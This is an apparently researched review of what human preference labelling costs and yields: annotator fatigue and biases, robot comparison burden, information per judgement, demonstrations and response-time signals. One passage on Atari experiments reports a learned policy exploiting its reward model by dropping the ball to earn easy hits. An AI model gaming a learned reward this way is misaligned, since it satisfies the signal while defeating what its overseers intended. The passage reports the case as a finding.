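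The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when they all did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. But the students labelled 901 tweets nearly simultaneously, which also suggests that they may have been working side by side. The labelling tool hid their answers from each other, but they could still have talked. The later batches also overlapped with coursework deadlines and exam preparation, so fatigue from labelling is only one possible cause of the decline.

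Shorter sessions may cause little or no decline. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw texts from two groups of writers and picked the one that seemed more human. They picked the control group's text 45.9% of the time in the first third of a session, 45.7% in the middle third and 46.0% in the last. But the test could easily have missed a small effect, because the judges' choices were always close to an even split.

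Nobody outside the project can check most preference datasets for annotator fatigue. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that these datasets usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload. They worry that shared working conditions could bias many annotators' answers in the same direction, and that collecting more labels would not cancel the error.

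Suppose rested annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 50% of the time and tired annotators pick it 60% of the time. If half the labels come from tired annotators, the longer answer wins 55% of the time on average, and collecting more labels in the same proportion does not remove the bias. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gives the longer answer an extra reward of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but do not measure an effect.

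### Shortcuts

Annotators who do not want to compare every claim can judge by more visible features, of which length is the best documented. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), people slightly favoured the longer of two answers, and did so a little more than AI judges. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators rated dense answers with many references as better, even when the references were not credible or relevant.

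The largest of these datasets covers formatting as well. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models. They estimated how much each feature raised the odds of winning when an answer had one standard deviation more of it than its rival:

| Feature | Increase in odds | Chance of winning, starting from 50% |
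|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

Each effect is small, but adjusting for all the measured features together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The link with bold text was also much weaker in conversations with several turns, which would fit with users reading more closely. But users chose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

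These preferences may be reasonable, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold text can make an answer easier to use. Bologna and colleagues have better evidence of a shortcut, because the same group of physicians judged the same answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence. Answers written by doctors were shorter on average than those from the two language models, and scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when judged as a whole but 0.99 when judged by sentence. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the physicians mistook length and polish for correctness in whole answers, and that judging one sentence at a time made these qualities easier to separate from correctness.

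None of this shows that haste causes shortcuts. A direct test would give annotators the same pairs under different time limits. The closest experiment varied mental load rather than time and did not involve preference labels. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) had 1,648 people make everyday choices, such as how to travel or which job to take, after a conversation with a chatbot. In the harder conversations, people had to keep track of several musicians' fees and ratings, which the chatbot gave only relative to one another.

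People reported higher mental demand after the harder conversations. In some of the choices, they were also more influenced by how the chatbot worded the options or by which one it presented as the current arrangement. This makes it plausible that people rely more on shortcuts under mental load, but choosing a job offer is very different from comparing two answers.

### When more time helps

Very fast judgements are often poor. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, the fastest quarter of responses, all under 10.6 seconds, were close to random, while slower readers showed a clearer preference. Otherwise, speed is a weak guide to quality. Abdulmumin and colleagues' annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but their speed did not predict their agreement. They sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. A practised annotator can be quick and careful, so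 a minimum time per judgement will mainly catch people who click at random.

More time helps when an annotator has missed something in the answer. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians who rated answers sentence by sentence spent nearly twice as long on each one as when they rated it whole. Their agreement (kappa) on correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, but their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because it is hard to judge a single sentence's relevance outside the full answer. Rating three sentences instead of six gave very similar results in about half the time, roughly as fast as rating the whole answer.

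Giving annotators more time reduces disagreement much less when they have different preferences. One reader may prefer a brief answer and another a thorough one, and an hour of thought may not change either view. The Setswana annotators disagreed most often about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute much of this to irony and indirect criticism that native speakers can reasonably read either way, and they do not count such disagreement as error.

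A project can distinguish differences in preference from inconsistent judgement by having several people judge the same pairs more than once. Annotators who make the same choice each time but differ from one another probably have different preferences. Annotators who contradict their own earlier choices may have been careless, or may have found the answers almost equal. Giving them more time on a sample of these pairs would help show which.

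Discussion is a less reliable test. Gooding and colleagues report that researchers on Stiennon's team agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest, but on 95% of pairs they had discussed. Some researchers may have noticed an error they had missed, and others may have given way to a colleague. Asking each person to judge the pair again alone a few days later would help show which had happened, but each person would have to make another judgement.

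## What it costs a person to judge a robot

An annotator who compares two written answers can skim or stop early. A person who compares two robot movements has to watch them, and a movement takes as long as it takes. If the clips play one after the other, the time per judgement has a lower bound:

t ≥ length of clip A + length of clip B

Playing both clips at once cuts the minimum viewing time to the length of the longer clip, but the annotator then has to follow two movements together. Fast-forwarding also saves time, but it hides how quickly and abruptly the robot moves, which may be what the annotator cares about. In 2017, people comparing simulated robots needed only 3 to 5 seconds per answer because the clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds. Few household tasks fit into a clip that short, and an annotator may have to watch to the end to see whether a robot delivers a cup of coffee without spilling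 it.

Comparing a physical robot's attempts also takes time to reset the scene. Suppose a robot takes 24 seconds to wrap a cable around a fixture and someone needs 30 seconds to unwrap it. Two attempts and two resets take 108 seconds, so a person could make at most 33 comparisons an hour, even if they judged instantly. Both attempts should also start from the same conditions, or the person may end up judging the starting position. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is hard to arrange because a robot's actions are often irreversible.

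The number of robots also limits how many people can work at once, whereas text annotators can all work at the same time. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019) had 54 people steer robot arms over the internet, using their phones as controllers. The team had three arms, and each could serve one person at a time. Everyone else waited in a queue, so more volunteers would only have made it longer. In one week the team recorded 111 hours of demonstrations, or 37 hours per arm.

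Safety is another reason to keep people away from the physical robot. An informative comparison may include a bad movement, such as passing a knife close to someone's face. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used simulated movements with its participants because running arbitrary ones on a real arm is unsafe. A safety filter would remove the dangerous movements, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model trained on their answers would score bad behaviour too highly.

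### Only one person knows the answer

A company that needs 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers can divide them among 40 contractors, but this does not work when a robot has to learn how one person wants things done. *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a robot that packs someone's belongings. That person knows which objects are fragile, which belong together, and whether saving space matters more than protecting the contents, while a hired annotator could only guess.

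Kotapati and colleagues had 12 participants play the resident in sessions of about 90 minutes. In each of three packing tasks, the robot placed an object, the participant corrected the placement, and the robot applied the correction after the other objects had moved. Participants gave corrections either to a remote expert, who steered the arm while they talked, or to a voice program that turned one spoken instruction into a target position. If each participant gave one correction per task in each condition, a session produced six corrections, or one every 15 minutes, although some of that time presumably went to instructions and questionnaires. With the remote expert, each correction took two people's time. The voice program did about as well as the expert in two of the three tasks, but more participants considered the expert reliable.

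Users with similar tastes can share some of the work. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort users into a few groups while training one reward model per group, so each user's labels also help the others in the group. They note that a single user's labels are few, noisy and expensive to collect. They add that a separate policy for every user would be hard to approve for medical exoskeletons, which must meet regulatory requirements such as software validation and clinical evaluation.

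In one set of experiments, 30 programs stood in for users, and each labelled 50 or 100 short clips of simulated walking robots as good or bad. The programs scored movements by a formula, with errors added in some runs. With three or five groups of users, the policies satisfied users better on average than either one shared policy or separate policies trained on each user's own labels. The experiments show that pooling labels can work when users really do fall into groups, but they didn't measure how much time or mental effort a person would need to give 50 labels.

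### A study of people with paralysis

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured the burden of judging a robot for people who might one day depend on one. They recruited ten adults, with an average age of 45, who had partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and ALS (a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement). Participants watched videos of a wheeled robot with one arm fetching objects in a kitchen and bringing them to a user. The aim was to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how much distance it should keep.

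Each participant tried three ways of expressing these preferences, in varying order:

- In the questionnaire, they chose a level for each setting in seven parts of the task.
- In the pairwise comparisons, they chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour, with the goal of covering every possible pair.
- In the open feedback, they watched the task in stages and said or typed what they thought. A language model then turned their comments into rules for the robot.

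| Method | Average time | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Spoken or written feedback | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min, when the researchers stopped the session | No, 41 ± 2 of 153 |

The researchers set the 30-minute limit in advance to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants averaged about 44 seconds per comparison, so all 153 would have taken about 112 minutes, or 18 times as long as the open feedback, if they had kept up the same pace. They finished 41 comparisons, fewer than the 50 labels per user that Kim and colleagues used in their experiments to represent scarce feedback, although those labels concerned one clip each and might take less time.

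The work of comparing every pair grows quickly with the number of configurations. A set of m configurations contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 18 configurations produce 153 pairs. Adding one more setting with three levels would give 54 configurations and 1,431 pairs.

Participants also rated their workload on NASA-TLX. In Shankar and colleagues' chart of the scores, open feedback had a lower average workload than pairwise comparisons on all six scales. Its scores were closer to the questionnaire's. Open feedback took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants found it less mentally and physically demanding and felt that they had done better. Its average scores for effort and frustration were slightly worse.

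The researchers attribute those two scores to one participant, who had done the pairwise comparisons immediately before the open feedback and was still exhausted. Without this person, open feedback also scored lower than the questionnaire on effort and frustration. Removing one of ten people after seeing the results is a weak basis for a ranking, especially since others probably did the tasks in the same order without a similar effect. Still, the case suggests that half an hour of comparisons can leave someone tired enough to affect the next task.

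Most participants agreed that the robot settings derived from their comments were appropriate. The comments were short, averaging 73 words and ranging from 4 to 226. But Shankar and colleagues could not test whether the comments led to better behaviour than comparisons would have, because nobody finished the comparisons. The study therefore shows which method is less tiring, but not which one teaches a robot more per minute.

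The study also put the pairwise method at a disadvantage by asking participants about every pair, which isn't necessary. In the time the open feedback took, a participant could have answered eight or nine comparisons, and that might have been enough if they were well chosen. Shankar and colleagues argue that even active querying, which selects the comparisons expected to be most informative, asks too much of people with severe impairments, but they did not test this.

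The study's use of recorded video is another limitation. The researchers cite earlier work in which people reacted similarly to videos and to real robots in simple tasks, but a robot arm approaching a wheelchair may feel different from one on a screen. Live comparisons would also have taken longer, because the robot would have needed to reset each time. Ten people cannot represent everyone with paralysis, and all ten could speak or type. Someone with severely impaired speech might find it easier to pick one of two options than to describe what is wrong.

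### Six questions instead of 153

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much a robot can learn from a handful of comparisons. Their program starts with several guesses about what the user might want and plans the best path for each. It then shows the user the pair of paths whose comparison should best reveal which guess is right. It can also change the simulated surroundings, for instance by moving objects on a table, so that the paths differ more clearly.

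The team recruited 25 people on a university campus. In one task, a robot had to carry coffee across a cluttered table without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. Participants answered six questions per task with each of three methods (CRED and two alternatives), 36 in total. The first alternative chose the most informative pairs from random paths in random surroundings. The second planned paths from the program's current best guess and added some random variation.

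The table gives medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | CRED | Random paths | Best-guess paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| "It was easy to choose" (out of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

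CRED was significantly more accurate than both alternatives, except against random paths in the table task. Six questions were too few for the delivery task. In simulation, the learned reward for that task stabilized only after about 16 questions.

The random paths did much worse with people than in simulation. With simulated users, they were competitive with CRED in the delivery task. Real participants found them the hardest to choose between, and the learned reward was less accurate. Tung and colleagues say that these paths are harder to interpret. A simulated user calculates its answer from the reward formula, so it can handle a strange, wandering path as easily as a sensible one. Counting the questions a simulated user needs can therefore underestimate the effort a method requires from people.

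At the 44 seconds per comparison measured by Shankar and colleagues, six questions would take under four and a half minutes, about as long as their questionnaire. But participants in the CRED study saw each path as arrows on a picture and never watched a robot before choosing, so clip length did not set a minimum time for each comparison. They also knew what they were supposed to prefer, so they didn't have to form a preference. Tung and colleagues name the amount of computing as a limitation. If the program searches for the next question while the user waits, the search adds to the user's time.

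### Telling people what to look at

Merker and colleagues started from a different problem, which is that people cannot attend to everything at once when they show a robot how to do something. Someone who guides an arm carrying coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but forget about the distance to the person at the table. The robot then learns something misleading about that distance, and the person wastes the first comparisons correcting it.

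The method has two parts. The first changes the program's estimate of the person's preferences before it asks any questions. The program keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the person handled well, discards what it learned about the features they neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects do not matter. As a result, the most informative questions are about the neglected features. The second part is an explanation that names the uncertain feature and asks the person to focus on it.

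In simulation, the corrected starting point improved the quality of the chosen movements by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active querying across 20 set-ups. The abstract's figure of "up to 30.8%" comes from a single set-up after four questions.

Each of the 12 participants in the user study worked with the corrected starting point alone, the explanation alone, both, and neither. They answered ten questions on each of two tasks in all four conditions, for a total of 80 questions per person. After ten questions, the corrected starting point and the explanation had each significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects.

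Only the explanation reduced the workload. The corrected starting point made no detectable difference to it (p = 0.985), although it produced questions that were more informative for the program. In the CRED study, better questions also felt easier, possibly because CRED replaced confusing paths with purposeful ones, while Merker and colleagues mainly changed which feature differed between the two movements.

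Explanations also had a drawback. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others, and another preferred to balance the features alone. The simulations point to the same problem. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, focused answers helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest. Participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly.

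The learning results are a best case because the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features and told participants what the goals were. A robot in someone's home would have to work out that list from imperfect demonstrations.

### Showing the robot instead

The main alternative to judging a robot is to show it what to do. Merker and colleagues compared the workload ratings from their explanation conditions with those from an earlier study in which people corrected a robot by guiding its arm by hand.

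| NASA-TLX score | Comparisons | Guiding the arm by hand | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| All six scales | 17.4 | 24.2 | No (p = 0.205) |
| The five scales without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | No (p = 0.658) |

Physical demand accounts for about two thirds of the difference in the overall score. Without it, the two methods score similarly, so comparisons spared people the physical work, and there was no evidence that they required more mental work. The evidence is limited because the two groups were different people in different studies. Each group had only 12 people, so a moderate difference in mental effort, in either direction, could easily have been missed.

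The controls also affect how tiring a demonstration is. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, using a joystick, and making hand gestures in front of a sensor. The team then replayed each of the 168 demonstrations, usually at least three times, to see whether the robot could repeat the task. The table gives the average length of a demonstration, with the share of successful replays in brackets.

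| Method | Picking up a peg | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 17.4 s (88.0%) | 19.5 s (83.0%) | 24.0 s (58.1%) |
| Joystick | 26.1 s (99.2%) | 39.2 s (80.3%) | 65.3 s (53.1%) |
| Gestures | 38.2 s (92.7%) | 41.6 s (72.2%) | 74.8 s (48.8%) |

Including the time lost to failed attempts, each working cable demonstration takes roughly 41 seconds when guiding by hand, 123 seconds with the joystick and 153 seconds with gestures (the length of a demonstration divided by the success rate).

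On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the mental demand of guiding the robot by hand at 1.71, compared with 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures. The joystick was the least physically demanding, at 1.57, but it was more frustrating than guiding by hand (3.57 against 2.14). People who used it had to break each movement into separate shifts and rotations and think about which button to press. The study had only eight participants, and every average is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

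For someone who can move the arm, a demonstration can be quicker than a comparison. The three tasks took 17 to 24 seconds to demonstrate by hand, while participants in the paralysis study needed 44 seconds to choose between two videos. The people and tasks differed too much to compare these times directly, and harder tasks take much longer to demonstrate. Demonstrations in the RoboTurk dataset, which included searching a cluttered bin and laying out laundry, averaged 186 seconds. A better reason than time to choose comparisons is that they require neither strength nor skill with the controls, so people who could never guide the arm themselves can still make them.

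### Large robot models use few human comparisons

The newest robot systems include vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. Developers first train them to imitate demonstrations. Some then add preference training, as chatbot developers do, but recent examples use very few human comparisons or none.

| Work | Where the preferences came from | Human input for this step |
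|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Successful, failed and altered recordings | No new human comparisons |
| *NORA-1.5* | A predictive model and recorded expert actions | No human comparisons |
| Xia and colleagues | A person who took over when the robot struggled | 50 supervised runs per task |

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They note that human preference labels for robot behaviour are limited, so they built pairs of videos where they already knew which one should be preferred. Some pairs showed a successful attempt and a failed one. Others showed two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them, or a normal video and a version that partly ran backwards.

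This saves people a lot of time. If each of a million recordings were paired just once, a person would need about 6,100 hours to judge the 500,000 comparisons at 44 seconds each. People still contributed much of the data, since the recordings include human demonstrations. These pairs also mainly teach a model to tell success from failure. They don't show whether a particular user wants the robot to keep further from a wheelchair when it completes the task either way.

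*NORA-1.5* (2025) describes a similar approach for training the policy itself. One program estimates whether an action brings the robot closer to its goal, and another measures how far the action is from what an expert did. Their results together determine which of two actions counts as better. The policy then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. The policy performed better on two simulated benchmarks than it had after imitation alone.

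Xia and colleagues had a person correct the robot instead of making comparisons. They trained OpenVLA, an existing vision-language-action model, on 300 expert demonstrations of four simulated tasks. An operator then watched the robot work and, when it ran into trouble, took over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop device for steering in three dimensions. The method marks the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and the operator's corrections as desirable, so one intervention labels many steps and nobody has to recreate the same situation twice. The team collected 50 such runs per task, or 200 in total. This number understates the work, because the operator has to watch every run in full, including those in which nothing goes wrong.

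People also check the reward models that replace human raters. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) uses human preference ratings of 1,000 test cases to measure how closely several robot reward models agree with people. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, its own model reached 0.42 when it scored one recording at a time and 0.55 when it compared two. The paper's threshold for strong agreement is 0.50, but even at 0.55 the model and the human raters would rank the robot's attempts differently in many cases.

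## How much a judgement tells the learner

Whether an hour of judging is worth the time and effort depends on how much the reward model learns from the answers. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the same chance of winning, the annotator's choice provides one bit.

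An answer that the reward model could already predict is worth less. An answer that had a probability of p carries −log2 p bits. If A was 95% likely to win, a choice of A carries 0.07 bit and a choice of B carries 4.32 bits. B wins so rarely that the average is only 0.29 bit. This average is the entropy of the choice:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 1 bit, when p is 0.5, so two-way choices cannot average more than one bit each.

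### What mistakes cost

Some answers are slips that reveal nothing about what the annotator wants. To allow for this, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, measure the learner's uncertainty about the answer as entropy and subtract the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the annotator's preferences exactly.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better output, and the annotator picks the wrong one with probability e. The learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Someone who knew the annotator's preferences still could not predict the slips, which leaves an uncertainty of H(e). The most a choice can carry is therefore

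1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the error rate e is 5% and each choice carries at most 0.71 bit. One wrong answer in 20 removes 29% of the information because nothing marks which answer is wrong.

The error rate may be much higher for text. When ten people judged pairs of ChatGPT answers again after three days, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Two judgements of a pair match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. Setting this to 0.68 gives e = 0.20, so each judgement provides 0.28 bit and one bit takes 3.6 judgements.

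This estimate assumes that people's preferences stayed the same for three days, that their mistakes on the two days were independent, and that every pair was equally hard. It also ignores the participants' option of answering "about the same".

The assumption that all pairs are equally difficult matters a lot. Suppose instead that people are always right on 36% of the pairs and guess on the other 64%. They would still give the same answer 68% of the time when shown a pair again, but 32% of their answers would be wrong. Each answer carries 0.10 bit if the learner can't distinguish the guesses from the firm choices, and an average of 0.36 bit if it can, because it can then ignore the guesses and use only the rest.

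By the same arithmetic, asking several people about one pair makes its label more reliable but gives the learner less information per hour than asking about new pairs. With e at 0.20 and independent mistakes, three judgements of three different pairs carry up to 0.83 bit. Three judgements of the same pair carry 0.59 bit, or 0.52 if the project keeps only the majority choice.

### Bits per hour

Dividing an hour by the time per judgement gives the number of answers per hour, and each answer carries at most one bit. The last two columns apply the two error rates above to every task, but only as an illustration, because nobody measured those rates on all three tasks.

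| What the annotator compares | Time per answer | Most bits per hour | With 5% errors | With 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short robot clips | 4 s | 900 | 642 | 250 |
| Two language model outputs | 45.2 s | 80 | 57 | 22 |
| Two long answers based on a document | 419 s | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.4 |

An annotator comparing long answers for eight hours would supply at most 69 bits. An annotator watching robot clips could supply more than that in five minutes if they made no mistakes.

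Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) write in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that preferences provide "only a few hundred bits per hour per human", which agrees with the figures for clips. Their annotators compared clips of video games at about 750 labels an hour and got 5% to 10% of them wrong. That comes to between 400 and 535 bits an hour if the two clips are equally likely to be preferred.

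The answers were easier to predict in games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Two random clips from these games often contain no points, so the answer is that they are equally good. Ibarz and colleagues note that such games produce fewer informative labels.

The number of bits also doesn't measure whether the annotator has the intended goal in mind, since a consistent annotator with the wrong goal supplies as many bits as one with the right goal. In Pong and Breakout, contractors favoured clips in which the player hit the ball over clips in which it scored. The reward models learned this preference accurately, so the player could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

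### Rankings, ratings and comments

A judgement with more than two possible answers can give the learner more than one bit. The maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, and an annotator reaches it only by using all of them equally often and making no mistakes.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two outputs | 2 | 1.0 |
| The same, with "equally good" allowed | 3 | 1.6 |
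| Choice marked as slight or clear | 4 | 2.0 |
| Rating of one output from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Ranking of four outputs | 24 | 4.6 |
| Pointing out the worst of 40 sentences | 40 | 5.3 |
| Ranking of nine outputs | 362,880 | 18.5 |

Four outputs can be ranked in 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so a ranking carries log2 24, or about 4.6, bits. It yields six pairs for training but carries less than six bits because some of the answers follow from others. Someone who puts A above B and B above C has already placed A above C. The pairs overlap more in InstructGPT's longest rankings, which had nine outputs and carried 18.5 bits, or about half a bit for each of their 36 pairs.

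Ranking several answers together can yield more information for the same reading time than comparing them in separate pairs. At the reading and decision speeds used earlier, two separate comparisons of 100-word answers take 136 seconds and give at most 2 bits. Ranking four such answers to one prompt takes 138 seconds, with up to five decisions, and gives at most 4.6 bits. However, the annotator has to keep four answers in mind, and any rereading would reduce the advantage.

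Ratings lose much of their theoretical advantage when people use the scale imprecisely. Suppose an annotator who means to give a 3 is equally likely to give a 2, 3 or 4, and is just as imprecise at the other levels. Each rating then carries 0.95 bit, less than one error-free comparison. However, the annotator has to read only one output to give a rating, rather than the two needed for a comparison.

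Comments can give the learner far more information than a click. Marking the worst sentence in a pair of 20-sentence answers gives up to 5.3 bits. This adds little work for someone who has just read both answers. In the study of long answers, marking about ten spans per pair added only 9% to the time. Open comments have no fixed maximum because the number of possible sentences is practically unlimited. But a person may write at length about something that barely affects the reward, and a language model has to interpret the comment. The people with paralysis who commented on a robot wrote or said an average of 73 words, and nobody knows how many comparisons would have given the same information.

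Nadagouda and colleagues report that, in earlier work, labels such as "poor" and "excellent" and users' own corrections sped up learning but placed a higher cognitive load on the user.

### Knowing how strong a preference is

A simple choice between two options doesn't record how much better the winner is. Ibarz and colleagues give the example of three clips worth 10, 11 and 100 points. An annotator prefers both the 11-point clip and the 100-point clip to the 10-point one, and the two labels are identical. The reward model can learn the difference only from other comparisons that happen to link these clips.

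Knowing how strongly a person prefers one option to another can also reduce the number of questions they need to answer. In an example adapted from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), someone strongly prefers apples to oranges but only slightly prefers apples to bananas. We can infer that they prefer bananas to oranges without asking them to compare the two.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested two measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowdworkers judged each pair of language model answers. The measures were the strength that workers stated ("slight" or "clear") and how much the four workers agreed. The team ranked comparisons by strength and trained reward models to predict larger reward gaps for stronger preferences. They then scored the models on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models.

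Using stated preference strength raised the score by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, which was not significant (p = 0.414). The team points out that people's reports of how strong their preferences are tend to be noisy. Using agreement raised the score by 3.0 points, and a model trained this way needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. Measuring agreement takes no extra judgements if a project already collects several per pair, but a project that asks one person about each pair would have to quadruple its judgements to copy MultiPref, which would far outweigh a 30% saving in pairs.

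### Adding demonstrations

A demonstration records information much more densely than a series of comparisons. At each step of an Atari game, the player picks one of 18 actions, which gives up to 4.2 bits. At 15 steps per second, an hour of play gives up to 225,000 bits, 300 times as many as 750 comparisons can provide. The useful amount is far smaller, because a player's next move is usually easy to guess and many moves have little to do with the goal.

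Ibarz and colleagues tested how much of this advantage holds in practice. They first trained a policy to imitate an expert game tester, then improved it with a reward model trained on comparisons. They tested this method against training from comparisons alone on nine games, using between 1,133 and 6,800 labels per run. At 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game.

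In some runs, the program also used the demonstrations to make labels without an annotator. It paired early clips of the policy with clips of the expert and marked the expert's clip as better, which added 1,000 labels to the first 500.

The paper concludes that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score across the nine games was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Scores were scaled from 0 for random play to 1 for the best result on each game. The saving was larger in Qbert, where demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons (2.9 hours of human work in total) led to a better score than 6,800 comparisons alone (9.1 hours).

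Demonstrations helped most in games where random play rarely finds anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy made no progress from comparisons alone, so extra labels could not replace demonstrations within the range tested. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, made a significant difference, and half worked about as well as all of them.

The benefits did not extend to every game:

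- In Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, demonstrations made no significant difference.
- In Enduro they did harm, because the expert played worse than the trained policies and imitation held the policy back.
- In Breakout the automatic labels hurt performance. The expert did not use the best-known strategy, which is to tunnel behind the wall, yet the program still marked the expert's clips as better.

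Most of the labels in these experiments came from a program that knew the game score, and the team converted the number of labels into hours. Human contractors gave comparisons only in runs that also used demonstrations, so the team did not measure how much time demonstrations saved compared with using human comparisons alone. The contractors' labels worked about as well as the program's in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

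### Response time as a free signal

The time an annotator takes to choose may reveal the strength of a preference without extra work. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* points out that ordinary time stamps are enough to measure this time, even in experiments that weren't designed to record it.

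Psychologists often describe such decisions with the drift-diffusion model. A person who compares A and B gathers evidence over time, and the running total starts at zero. It drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which is the difference in reward, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person picks A when the total reaches a threshold a, and B when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a higher threshold, and so takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. The model gives two formulas:

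P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

Average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av), or a² when v = 0

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When the threshold is one half, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so the drift-diffusion model adds a prediction about time to the usual method.

The table below uses a threshold of 1 and gives response times relative to the time for a pair of equally good outputs. The last column shows how many choices without response times are needed to estimate v as precisely as one choice with its response time. This number is sinh(2v) / (2v), which comes from applying the error formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) to a single pair that people judge repeatedly.

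| Difference in reward (v) | Better output wins | Decision time | Plain choices per timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

When v doubles from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, but the decision takes about half as long. At v = 4 people pick the worse output only once in 3,000 answers, so choices alone barely distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. Response times add nothing for evenly matched outputs. They also add little when a developer only wants to know which of two outputs is better, because the choices already show this for strong preferences. Response times help by measuring the size of the gap between outputs, which helps the reward model generalise.

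### What response times have saved so far

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) was the first paper to use response times for this kind of learning under a fixed budget. The learner has a limited amount of a person's time to find the option that person likes best. It scores each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average decision time. According to the drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals v / a. The learner then fits a linear formula for the reward to these ratios.

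The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three real datasets and simulated their answers. In all three, the learner was less likely to pick the wrong option when it used response times. A common alternative is to ask mainly about close pairs, where choices carry the most information. This did worse, partly because people take longer over close pairs and use up the available time. But the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model by design, so the results do not show that real people's response times are as informative.

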